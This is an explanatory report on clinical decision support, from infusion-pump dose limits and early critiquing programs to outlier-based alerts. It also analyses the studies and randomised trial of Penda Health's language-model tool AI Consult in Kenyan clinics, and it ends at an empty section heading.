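When a pump is linked to the patient's electronic record, the nurse scans barcodes on the patient's wristband, the bag and the pump, and the record sends the pump the ordered drug, concentration and dose. The nurse then checks the settings and starts the infusion. Linking can prevent errors that dose limits miss, such as typing 0.4 instead of 0.1 or connecting the wrong bag. ECRI estimated that it could have prevented a further 47% of the problems it studied.

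Three studies compared error rates before and after linking, according to Borrelli and colleagues, who work for the pump manufacturer BD.

| Hospitals | Infusions with errors before linking | After linking |
|---|---|---|
| Three hospitals in San Diego | 41.1% | 32.4% |
| Two children's facilities in Louisville | 0.027% | 0.018% |
| An intensive care unit in Australia | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Errors fell in all three studies, but the starting rates differed more than 1,000-fold, so the researchers were clearly counting different things. The Australian study, for instance, included incorrect start and end times. In the Louisville study, errors fell from 39 to 29 in much larger samples.

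Borrelli and colleagues also write that linking cut programming errors with high-risk drugs from 84% to 16% in San Diego. The study's abstract, which appears in IVTeam's *Smart IV pumps and dose error reduction*, reports 21 errors with manual programming and four with automatic programming, so the percentages are shares of the same 25 errors. They cannot show how much safer automatic programming was without the number of infusions programmed each way.

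An independent review, *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* (Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues, 2026), reached a more cautious conclusion. It found five before-and-after studies and rated all of them at serious risk of bias because none had a control group. The studies mostly measured how staff used the pumps and recorded infusions, rather than harm to patients. A newer study of six Texas hospitals, described in IVTeam's *Integration of smart infusion pumps with electronic medical records*, found fewer alerts, and faster responses to those that remained, after the hospitals linked their pumps to electronic medical records.

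Linking also changes the nurse's role in the check. A US hospital manager interviewed for *Optimising ePrescribing in hospitals through the interoperability of systems and processes* said that nurses now only had to click to accept the settings for heparin, a blood thinner. If the order is wrong, accepting it sends the error to the pump, much as the barcode scan in San Francisco confirmed an order for 39 tablets. The dose limits are still useful here because they are independent of the order.

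Only about 9–15% of US hospitals had linked their pumps to their records, according to the surveys that Borrelli and colleagues cite.

### Guidance for hospitals and manufacturers

ISMP advises hospitals to run nearly all infusions through pumps with dose limits, use the pumps' drug library for more than 95% of infusions, and check that percentage monthly. It also recommends linking pumps to electronic records. ISMP's 2026 list still includes infusion errors and adds advice on drugs that nurses inject by hand. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 hospital best practices for medication safety*, hospitals should use a pump with dose limits when the correct injection is too slow to give reliably by hand.

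Meeting the 95% target ensures that the dose limits apply, but not that they are good. Souza and colleagues found no significant difference in alert or override rates between hospitals above and below the target.

ISMP also wants separate limits for a continuous infusion and for a bolus, a larger dose given quickly. A single limit would have to be high enough to permit the bolus, so it would not stop a nurse from accidentally leaving the pump running at the bolus rate.

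The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the pumps themselves. In guidance for manufacturers, FDA (2014) attributes many injuries to problems that better design testing could have prevented. The most frequently reported problems include software errors, failed alarms and user error.

The limit software can also fail. In April 2026, ICU Medical warned customers that its Plum Solo pump might not display a soft-limit alert under certain conditions. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) lists 13,613 affected pumps. Until a software update is ready, nurses programming a bolus have to look for a small icon beside the dose. A nurse who assumes that no alert means the dose is within limits could miss an overdose.

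Another fault could stop treatment. On Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix pumps, entering a rate with two leading zeros, such as 0010, could freeze the screen if the rate exceeded the library's limit, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA Class I recall*.

### When a hard limit is justified

A hospital can choose between a soft and a hard limit by comparing the harm each would cause. Let e be the share of entries beyond the limit that are mistakes, s the share of mistakes that nurses would correct after a soft alert, M the harm from an uncorrected mistake and D the harm from delaying a dose the patient needs. If nobody bypasses the library, a hard limit does less harm than a soft one when

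e × (1 − s) × M > (1 − e) × D.

Suppose nurses correct half of all mistakes after a soft alert. Perhaps 2% of norepinephrine entries just above 0.5 are mistakes, so a hard limit there is justified only if a mistake does more than 98 times as much harm as delaying a correct dose. If 95% of entries above 2 are mistakes, a hard limit there is justified even if a mistake does only about a ninth as much harm as a delay.

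Minimum concentrations are particularly well suited to hard limits. Suppose a norepinephrine bag contains 64 micrograms per millilitre but the nurse enters 16. The pump runs four times too fast to compensate for the lower concentration entered, so the patient receives four times the dose shown on the screen. Patient Safety Solutions, a patient safety newsletter, points out that a nurse may dismiss a soft "low concentration" alert as harmless, when the danger is an overdose. ISMP therefore recommends a hard minimum when nurses enter a concentration by hand. Pharmacies can prepare standard concentrations, so few patients would need an exception.

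Maximum doses are harder to set because a few very sick patients need unusually large doses. If the patient in the example deteriorates and the doctor orders 2.2, the pump blocks the dose during an emergency. The nurse can switch to basic mode, but must then calculate the rate, about 144 millilitres an hour, manually, and the pump will not check later changes to the dose. A hard limit that is slightly too low can therefore leave the sickest patients with less protection than a soft limit would.

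The delays in the warfarin trial showed that a hospital needs to set up a safe way past a hard limit before an emergency occurs. The Joint Commission advises hospitals to train staff in independent double checks for infusions that the library does not cover. A hospital could also create a separate library entry with a higher maximum for patients in severe shock, so the pump would still calculate the rate and check the dose. Nurses might select that entry for other patients to avoid alerts, so the committee would have to monitor how often they used it.

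## Programs that comment on a clinician's own decision

An infusion pump checks one dose against a range, but a treatment plan can be dangerous even when every dose is within range, for instance because the doctor has left out a drug the patient needs. A program has to examine more of the decision to catch that kind of mistake. In critiquing, the clinician decides first and the program comments on that decision.

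### ATTENDING and the anaesthetist's plan

Perry Miller developed an early medical example, ATTENDING, in Yale's anaesthesiology department. An anaesthetist entered a plan for an operation and the program critiqued it. In *ATTENDING*, Miller (1983) contrasted this with other medical programs, which in effect tried to tell the doctor what to do. He thought doctors might accept a critique more readily, and that it could avoid certain social, medical and legal drawbacks.

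A program that issues its own plan could create a legal problem for a doctor who departs from it, because the record will contain written advice that the doctor rejected. A rejected critique leaves a similar record, but only on the disputed points.

The medical argument concerns risk, since Miller (1983) wrote in *Medical Plan-Analysis* that the central task is to identify, assess and discuss a plan's risks and the trade-offs between them. Suppose a patient with asthma needs an emergency operation soon after a meal. Placing a breathing tube quickly helps keep stomach contents out of the lungs, but the tube can cause the airways to spasm. Two good anaesthetists might weigh these risks differently. A program that issues a single plan must choose one approach, whereas a program that critiques the clinician's plan can accept either and point out its risk.

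Miller expected these advantages but had not demonstrated them. In 1983, anaesthesia residents were using ATTENDING in experimental teaching, where a discussion of risks is useful even if the plan is sound. A clinician with a full operating list would probably want fewer comments.

### Commenting without knowing the right answer

A program that gives advice needs only a description of the problem, while a critiquing program also needs the user's solution. In the Canadian defence research report *Critiquing systems for decision support*, Irandoust (2006) distinguishes two ways of evaluating that solution. A differential critic works out its own solution and comments where the user's differs. An analytical critic checks the user's solution for faults. Medication alerts are a simple form of analytical critiquing.

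An analytical critic can be useful even if it cannot solve the problem itself. For example, software can detect that two drugs are dangerous together without being able to choose a treatment. Irandoust therefore considers critiquing suitable for open-ended work, where nobody can give a program complete knowledge, and for users who are unwilling to let a program decide.

However, partial knowledge makes a lack of comment harder to interpret. The program makes no comment on a good plan, but it also makes none on a bad plan that its rules do not cover. A clinician who takes the lack of comment as approval will miss the bad plan.

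### Identifying antibodies in a blood bank

Some of the best evidence on critiquing comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, technologists look for antibodies in the patient's blood that could destroy donated red cells. They mix the patient's plasma with samples of test cells, each carrying a known set of antigens (the molecules that antibodies bind to), and record which samples react. If a sample does not react, the technologist can usually rule out antibodies to the antigens on it.

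Suppose one sample carries the antigens K and E and does not react, while another carries K and S and reacts. The first result rules out antibodies to K and E, so the second points to an antibody to S. A technologist who reports an antibody to K has overlooked the first sample, and a program can point that out. But a weak antibody sometimes fails to react with cells that carry its antigen, so a program that always treated a missing reaction as ruling out an antibody could object to a correct answer.

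Researchers at Ohio State University built the Antibody Identification Assistant, a program that critiques technologists' work as they identify antibodies. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who used the program with a control group who had no decision support. Across four cases, those who used it made significantly fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005).

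One of the four cases was partly beyond the program's knowledge. The group with the program still tended to do better on this case, although a technologist who simply trusted the program could have done worse than one working alone. The researchers called the improvement a trend, so it is much weaker evidence than the result for all four cases. A single case gives little statistical power. In two groups of 20, for example, a fall from 10 wrong answers to 5 would have a p-value of about 0.19. The result gives no sign that the program misled people, but doesn't rule it out.

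Guerlain and colleagues attribute the result to how the work is divided. Technologists who do the analysis themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning, and they receive each comment in the context of what they are doing. The computer can also detect slips in their reasoning.

A pilot study with 32 certified technologists compared two roles for the computer. In one version, the computer completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. In the other, technologists did the whole analysis and the computer critiqued it. The version that completed subtasks led to 29% more errors than the critiquing version, according to Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020) in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, first published in 1996.

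### When the computer's answer comes first

Some of the same researchers studied programs that propose an answer at the outset. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. The pilots worked with one of three designs, 10 to each:

- Pilots sketched their own routes, and the computer calculated fuel and arrival times.
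- Pilots could also specify the worst turbulence and rain they would accept and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- The computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

In one of the four cases, the computer generated a poor route because it treated the weather forecast as certain. The pilots knew that storms do not always move as forecast. The researchers wanted to find out whether pilots who received the suggestion immediately would fail to apply that knowledge.

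Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, report that among 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, a program's suggestion that came early in a person's own evaluation could significantly affect how that person assessed the situation and judged the alternatives. Leaving the final decision to a person is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the program may already have influenced the judgement that person needs to catch its mistakes.

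The blood-bank and flight-planning studies together suggest that people are less likely to over-rely on a program if they work through the problem first, though none establishes this directly. The larger blood-bank study compared critiquing with no help, so it shows that critiques reduced errors but not that they worked better than recommendations would have. The pilot study compared two kinds of help, but a computer that completes subtasks on request is different from one that gives a diagnosis. The flight-planning study varied when the suggestion appeared but had no critiquing version.

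Critiquing also changes two things at once. The person decides before the computer responds, and the computer responds only to faults. In research comparing AI-first and human-first workflows, people who decided first relied less on wrong recommendations, so order alone may account for part of critiquing's advantage.

Researchers have also tried to prevent overreliance by having programs explain their recommendations. Sivaraman and colleagues observe that such explanations are no longer a primary focus of healthcare AI research, and ask whether they address a problem that clinicians consider pressing. A clinician who receives a critique has already worked through the case and can compare the critique with their own reasoning, but saves no time on the original decision.

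### Critiquing in an emergency

An anaesthetist can write out a plan before surgery, but a doctor treating an injured patient forms a plan while carrying it out. *Critiquing*, a dissertation proposal from the University of Pennsylvania, outlines a program that would critique such a doctor's decisions in real time. The program would have to infer the doctor's plan before evaluating it, and if it inferred the wrong one, it might criticise a step that makes sense in the doctor's actual plan.

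Comments also interrupt a clinician who is focused on the patient. Gertner, Webber and Clarke argue that clinicians will ignore comments without immediate clinical relevance, just as they ignore the continual ringing of intensive care monitors. A correct comment about a step that could wait an hour would be a nuisance alert during resuscitation.

### Limits learned from past patients

Experts have to write rules for a critiquing program one at a time, and the rules cover only the mistakes the experts thought of. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012) instead derived limits from past records in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*. Their program estimates what clinicians usually do for similar patients and raises an alert when the actual decision is improbable.

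If x is the patient's condition and y is the decision, the program calculates

anomaly score = 1 − P(y | x),

where P(y | x) is the estimated probability of that decision for a patient in that condition. The program calculates this score for the patient's condition before the decision and again for the condition at the next daily check. The lower of the two is the alert score, so a decision has to look unusual both times to trigger an alert.

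Suppose 95% of similar patients receive the blood thinner heparin on the second day after heart surgery. If a doctor does not order it, the omission has a probability of 0.05 and an anomaly score of 0.95. By the next morning, new test results indicate bleeding, and only 30% of patients with such results receive heparin. The omission now has a probability of 0.7 and an anomaly score of 0.3. The alert score is therefore 0.3, so a program with a threshold of 0.8 gives no alert.

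Hauskrecht and colleagues used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients at a teaching hospital near Pittsburgh. They trained the program on 2,878 patients from 2002 to 2004 and tested it on 1,608 from 2005 and 2006. The program divided each record at 8 a.m. every day and described the patient's condition at that time with 9,282 features, such as the latest value of a laboratory test, how fast it was changing, and the time since a drug was last ordered.

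The researchers built separate models for each test or drug. They used support vector machines, a standard method for separating two groups of cases, to distinguish patients who received the order from those who did not. Each model used at most 15 clinical variables, with all the features that described them. The researchers kept the 706 of 1,149 models that predicted clinicians' decisions reasonably well. These models could detect a missing laboratory test, a missing drug, or a drug that the doctor had continued but most similar patients would have stopped taking.

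### How many of the alerts were useful

Fifteen physicians judged 222 alerts on 100 patients. Three of them reviewed each alert, and the researchers counted it as useful if at least two thought so.

| Type of alert | Useful, all alerts | Useful, alerts scoring 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Missing laboratory test | 67 of 101 (66%) | 51 of 70 (73%) |
| Drug continued unexpectedly | 32 of 66 (48%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
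| Missing drug | 22 of 55 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Total | 121 of 222 (55%) | 66 of 99 (67%) |

The share of alerts that were useful rose from 25% at the lowest scores to about two-thirds at the highest. A threshold of 0.8 would have removed 68 of the 101 useless alerts, but also 55 of the 121 useful ones.

High-scoring alerts were useful more often partly because more of them were about missing laboratory tests, the most useful type. These made up 70 of the 99 high-scoring alerts but only 31 of the other 123. Overall, 67% of high-scoring alerts and 45% of the rest were useful. If both groups had contained the same mix of types, the figures would have been about 61% and 47%.

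One useful alert concerned levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that a patient had taken before surgery. The hospital order covered one week, but the patient stayed longer and nobody renewed it. Software that checks orders as doctors enter them would miss this error because there was no new order to check.

Hauskrecht and colleagues compare their results favourably with published override rates for drug safety alerts. The comparison assumes that overrides approximate false alerts, but the chart reviews of medication alerts cast doubt on this. The physicians also judged old cases outside their clinical work, with no patient waiting and no stream of earlier alerts. They often disagreed, with pairs of reviewers agreeing on an alert's usefulness 59% to 80% of the time.

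The sample favoured high-scoring alerts and patients with several alerts, so a working system might have a different positive predictive value. Because the physicians reviewed only decisions that the program had flagged, the study does not estimate how many errors the program missed.

### Unusual care that is right and common care that is wrong

One objection to this method is that a clinician may have a good reason to treat a patient unusually. In one case, the program recommended continuing heparin for a patient who was returning to surgery because of persistent bleeding. The bleeding was recorded only in the written progress notes, which the program did not use. A program that uses a language model to read notes, such as AI Consult in Kenyan primary care, might avoid that error.

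In another case, the program recommended stopping warfarin because a test showed the patient's blood clotted slowly. But the patient had a mechanical heart valve, and such patients need stronger protection against clots. The right recommendation depended on both the test result and the valve, and the model had not learned how doctors manage the change from heparin to warfarin after valve surgery.

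Hauskrecht and colleagues accept that an unusual decision may be correct, but argue that unusual decisions are errors often enough to justify alerts. They expect better models and more information from the record to raise the share that are errors. The physicians' judgements support the claim about errors for the alerts they reviewed. Whether 55% is often enough also depends on how many alerts a clinician would receive in a day and how long each would take to assess.

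If most doctors make the same mistake, a program that compares decisions with common practice will treat the mistake as normal and flag the doctor who avoids it. For example, a program trained on hospital records from before 1989, when a trial showed that some drugs for extra heartbeats were harmful, could have produced an alert when a doctor withheld them.

Hauskrecht and colleagues propose continually updating the models to reflect current practice, but an updated model will still reproduce a mistake that remains common. It could even make the mistake more common if doctors follow the alerts and the model is then trained on their decisions. The researchers present the method mainly as a complement to expert rules, which can incorporate a trial's result before most doctors change their practice.

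### Learned limits and agreed limits

A hospital committee that sets a maximum dose can tell staff the limit and the reasons for it in advance. A doctor who disagrees can ask the committee to change it. With the outlier method, the limit on a decision depends on many features of the patient and on other doctors' past decisions. People still choose the alert threshold, but nobody has agreed that a particular patient should receive heparin on a particular day. The doctor may not know the limit until an alert appears.

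A limit learned from past cases is harder to challenge than a rule set by a committee. The message "Most similar patients received this drug" doesn't tell the doctor why they received it, or whether the program's measure of similarity includes the feature that led the doctor to decide otherwise. A committee can also change its rule on the day new evidence appears, while a model trained on earlier years will keep flagging the new treatment until enough doctors have adopted it.

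However, learned limits cover far more decisions than written rules, because no committee is likely to write rules for hundreds of tests and drugs that also take account of each patient's recent results. Hauskrecht and colleagues also note that hospitals often retire written rules because of false alerts.

A hospital could use the outlier method to find candidates for agreed limits. Clinicians would review the unusual decisions it detected in past records, discard those with good explanations and write rules for recurring errors. The levothyroxine case suggests a rule that would alert staff when the order for a long-term drug is about to expire and the patient is still in hospital. Staff could understand that limit before it triggered an alert, and the software would not need to predict what other doctors would do.

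## AI Consult in Kenyan primary care

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read free-text notes and comment on almost any condition, so nobody has to write a separate rule for each mistake. Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used one since 2024 to check its clinicians' decisions. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a supervised internship before seeing patients on their own.

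Before AI Consult, Penda used reminders based on written rules in its record software. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that these reminders helped raise adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but covered only some common conditions. The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, covered any condition, but clinicians had to click a button to get its advice. They did so in about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct advice. In January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that checks every visit and interrupts only for serious problems.

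### How an alert reaches the clinician

AI Consult checks five parts of the record: the vital signs and main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment. When a clinician finishes typing in one of these fields and moves to another, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The model returns a reason, a suggested action and one of three colours:

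- Green means no concern and appears as a check mark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

In one visit, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea. The drug also treats some intestinal parasites, but the stool test had found none. A red alert advised stopping the drug and continuing with rehydration and zinc, and the clinician removed it from the prescription. The clinician could also have acknowledged the alert and kept the drug, so a red alert is a soft limit. AI Consult has no hard limits.

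A yellow alert can matter as much as a red one. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described a case in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but a yellow alert advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had been too busy to open the alert, she could have sent him home without reading it.

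### Limits written as instructions

AI Consult's limits are written instructions, or prompts, rather than numbers like the dose limits in an infusion pump. Penda has a prompt for each part of the record, and each prompt defines the three colours and gives examples. In the treatment prompt, red covers antibiotics for a confirmed viral illness and a missing rehydration plan for a severely dehydrated child. Yellow covers an acceptable drug that is not the first choice. The prompt also includes local facts, such as that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, although its name sounds like a cephalosporin antibiotic.

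Written limits can depend on context, unlike a single numerical threshold. For example, notes that do not mention neck stiffness call for a red alert for a feverish child with a severe headache, who may have meningitis, but not for every patient with a headache. The disadvantage is that Penda has no numerical threshold to adjust, so staff who want to change how often red alerts appear have to reword the prompt or add examples, then test the effect.

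Prompts can also contain contradictory instructions. The published prompt for vital signs lists a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate or oxygen level as yellow, but a later line lists the same omission as red. One of the prompt's red examples is a four-year-old with a cough, difficulty breathing and no recorded breathing rate. The model could reasonably return either colour for such a child, so clinicians cannot know these limits in advance as precisely as they can know a maximum dose. One clinician complained in a survey that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management".

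### Choosing when to interrupt

Penda first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and retracting it was awkward. Checking each field as the clinician leaves it provides advice earlier, but the model may then evaluate unfinished work.

Early testing revealed a loop of red alerts. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while the clinician was typing notes, the software treated the click to acknowledge it as leaving the notes field. It then sent the half-written notes to the model, which could return another red alert. Penda's engineers fixed the loop by preventing acknowledgements from triggering a check.

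Red alerts also appeared too often for incomplete patient histories. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but recording them all would have required clinicians to change their note-taking drastically. Penda loosened the limit, and the prompt for clinical notes now reserves red for omissions that prevent a proper diagnosis or treatment. For example, a missing sexual history should not cause a red alert for a patient with a mild sore throat. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), Penda also had to stop alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, which its clinics do not routinely take.

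The first design had no green mark, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. After launch, many simultaneous requests slowed the responses, so Penda rewrote the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when any alert would have been too late, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

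### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly selected half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran the same checks but did not display the results. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Its main results come from the period after 1 March, when clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

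A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The error rates below are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

| Part of the visit | Error rate without AI Consult | Error rate with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
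| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors of every kind, but the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of their visits. Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

The physicians saw only the record, which is a weakness because AI Consult encourages fuller notes. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. The largest reduction was in history errors, which partly measure how thorough the notes are. A clinician can clear an alert about a missing neck examination by writing "neck soft", whether or not the examination was careful. Fuller notes are a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong diagnoses and wrong drugs.

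The physicians also often disagreed. When two of them rated the same treatment on a five-point scale, their scores were within one point of each other only 67% of the time. Since they did not know which group a record came from, random disagreement would be more likely to hide a benefit than to create one.

When Penda telephoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients had answered. What patients do after a visit seems to be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because some patients who are correctly sent home without an antibiotic go and look for one.

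### How much the colours reveal

Korom and colleagues also compared the physicians' ratings with the last colour the model had returned for each part of the visit.

| Last colour | History errors | Test errors | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 23% | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 15% | 31% | 21% | 34% |

A red response was a useful sign of errors in diagnosis and treatment. For tests, the colours were uninformative because errors were about equally common under all three.

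Physicians judged that about a third of the treatment plans that ended in green contained an error. Penda added the green check mark so that clinicians would not have to wait, but a check mark beside a treatment plan looks more like approval than no mark does. It could therefore lead clinicians to rely on the tool more than its accuracy justifies. The study did not measure the mark's effect on reliance or how many errors it led clinicians to overlook.

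### Coaching and the "left in red" rate

Penda tracked how clinicians responded to alerts using the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last AI Consult response for at least one part of the record was red. The rate was 35–40% in both groups during the first month, even though only one group could see the alerts. OpenAI attributes this to clinicians not yet knowing how important red alerts were. Technical faults that sometimes kept the pop-ups from appearing also contributed.

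In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic gave weekly coaching, and training sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Managers praised clinicians who used the tool well. Penda also sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and their decile among peers. By the end of the study, the rate was 20% in the AI group and still 40% in the other group.

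Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits with an initial red alert also fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. By the end, the share of visits that started with a red alert was 10 to 15 percentage points lower in the AI group, and the share that ended with one was 20 points lower. At least half of the final difference was therefore already present in the model's first responses. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write in the notes to avoid a red alert.

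Treatment errors fell by 4% in the first month, a result consistent with no effect, compared with 13% after coaching began. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for much of this improvement. But Penda had also made the software faster and revised the prompts, and clinicians had had more practice, so the study cannot separate the effect of coaching from the effects of these changes.

### Looking for harm

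Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, five about patients in the group without AI Consult and seven about patients in the AI group. Penda's quality team found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three cases from each group, the model had produced warnings that might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them.

Two of those six patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, whose clinician did not have access to the alerts. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model returned several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. The visit took place in the first month, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts. In three other cases in the AI group, the model missed the problem, which in one case was a drug that was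 unsafe in early pregnancy.

Safety reports capture only harm that someone notices. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) looked for bad advice directly by having physicians review 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians still had to request the tool's opinion. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%). Clinicians had fully or partly adopted it in 67 of those cases, but follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. In 118 of the reviewed records, the tool's advice had reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes.

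Penda's audit of 100 cases from the same early version had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in the 99 cases that Penda could assess would be about one in 3,000. The two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards, so any finding that the tool caused no harm depends heavily on who reviewed it.

The clinicians in the 2024 review adopted 58% of the harmful advice but changed their notes in only 38% of all visits. They had asked the earlier version for an opinion, often a long one covering the whole case, and may have been unsure what to do. The current version comments on a decision the clinician has already entered, as older critiquing programs did. This might make bad advice easier to reject, but nobody has compared the two versions to find out.

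OpenAI had a commercial interest in the 2025 study. It paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physicians who rated the records, and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much this involvement could have influenced the results. The researchers published their analysis code but could not release the patient data for others to check.

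### The randomised trial

A trial with more independent funding, from the Gates Foundation, began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 under the title *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

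The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a hospital, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. A panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted, without knowing which group the patient was in.

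Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, but the interval also includes no effect and slight harm. There were 14 deaths or hospitalisations in the AI group and 17 in the control group, too few to show a difference.

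### How a higher failure rate can become a lower odds ratio

The AI group had a higher failure rate, with an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08. The adjusted ratio is below 1 because it accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians.

The two groups attended different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. If treatment fails more often at the clinics that supplied a larger share of the AI group, that group's overall failure rate can be higher than the control group's even if the tool helps at every clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how.

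| | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 62 of 2,000 (3.1%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 78 of 4,000 (1.95%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because half of its patients attend the clinic with sicker patients, compared with a quarter of the control group. The odds ratios within each clinic are about 0.77 and 0.80.

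The adjusted result is the better estimate of the tool's effect, but it depends on a statistical model and on fewer than 200 failures. In a further analysis, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that NPR reported as not statistically significant was a decrease in the adjusted odds of failure. The number of failures was slightly higher with AI Consult.

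### What the trial could have detected

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The first study gave little reason to expect such a large effect. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of failures as it had of errors, the failure rate would fall from 2% to about 1.75%. Detecting that fall would take nearly 140,000 patients under the trial's assumptions about statistical power and clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, gave NPR a similar figure of 139,000.

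The benefit could be larger if the alerts mainly prevent the most dangerous errors, and smaller if most errors don't affect recovery. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the researcher Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own. Better decisions may therefore make little difference to how many patients recover within two weeks.

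In 2,000 records that the panel reviewed, clinicians with AI Consult had higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). But feverish patients received antibiotics about as often in both groups, and clinicians with AI Consult were no better at diagnosing malnutrition or high blood pressure. These last comparisons involved smaller numbers, so they could have missed modest effects.

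The trial's timing may also have reduced the difference between the groups. Some clinicians in the control group may have used AI Consult in the first study, which had ended only days earlier. If they had learned to avoid common mistakes, they would have kept that skill after losing access to the tool.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in another 42.4%. It judged 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and the rest neutral.

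Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decisions about the advice justified in 28.4% of cases and not justified in 71.6%.

Clinicians seem to have followed good advice incompletely more often than they rejected it outright, for example by correcting a diagnosis without ordering the test that should go with it. The panel found 716 decisions unjustified, but clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases. They had therefore followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions.

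Some alerts that gave safe and appropriate advice may still have been nuisance alerts. Njeri told NPR that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they were seldom wrong. The panel only read the records afterwards, so it could not tell whether a clinician had a good but unrecorded reason for not following the advice, such as a patient who could not afford the test.

### Does peer ranking leave autonomy intact?

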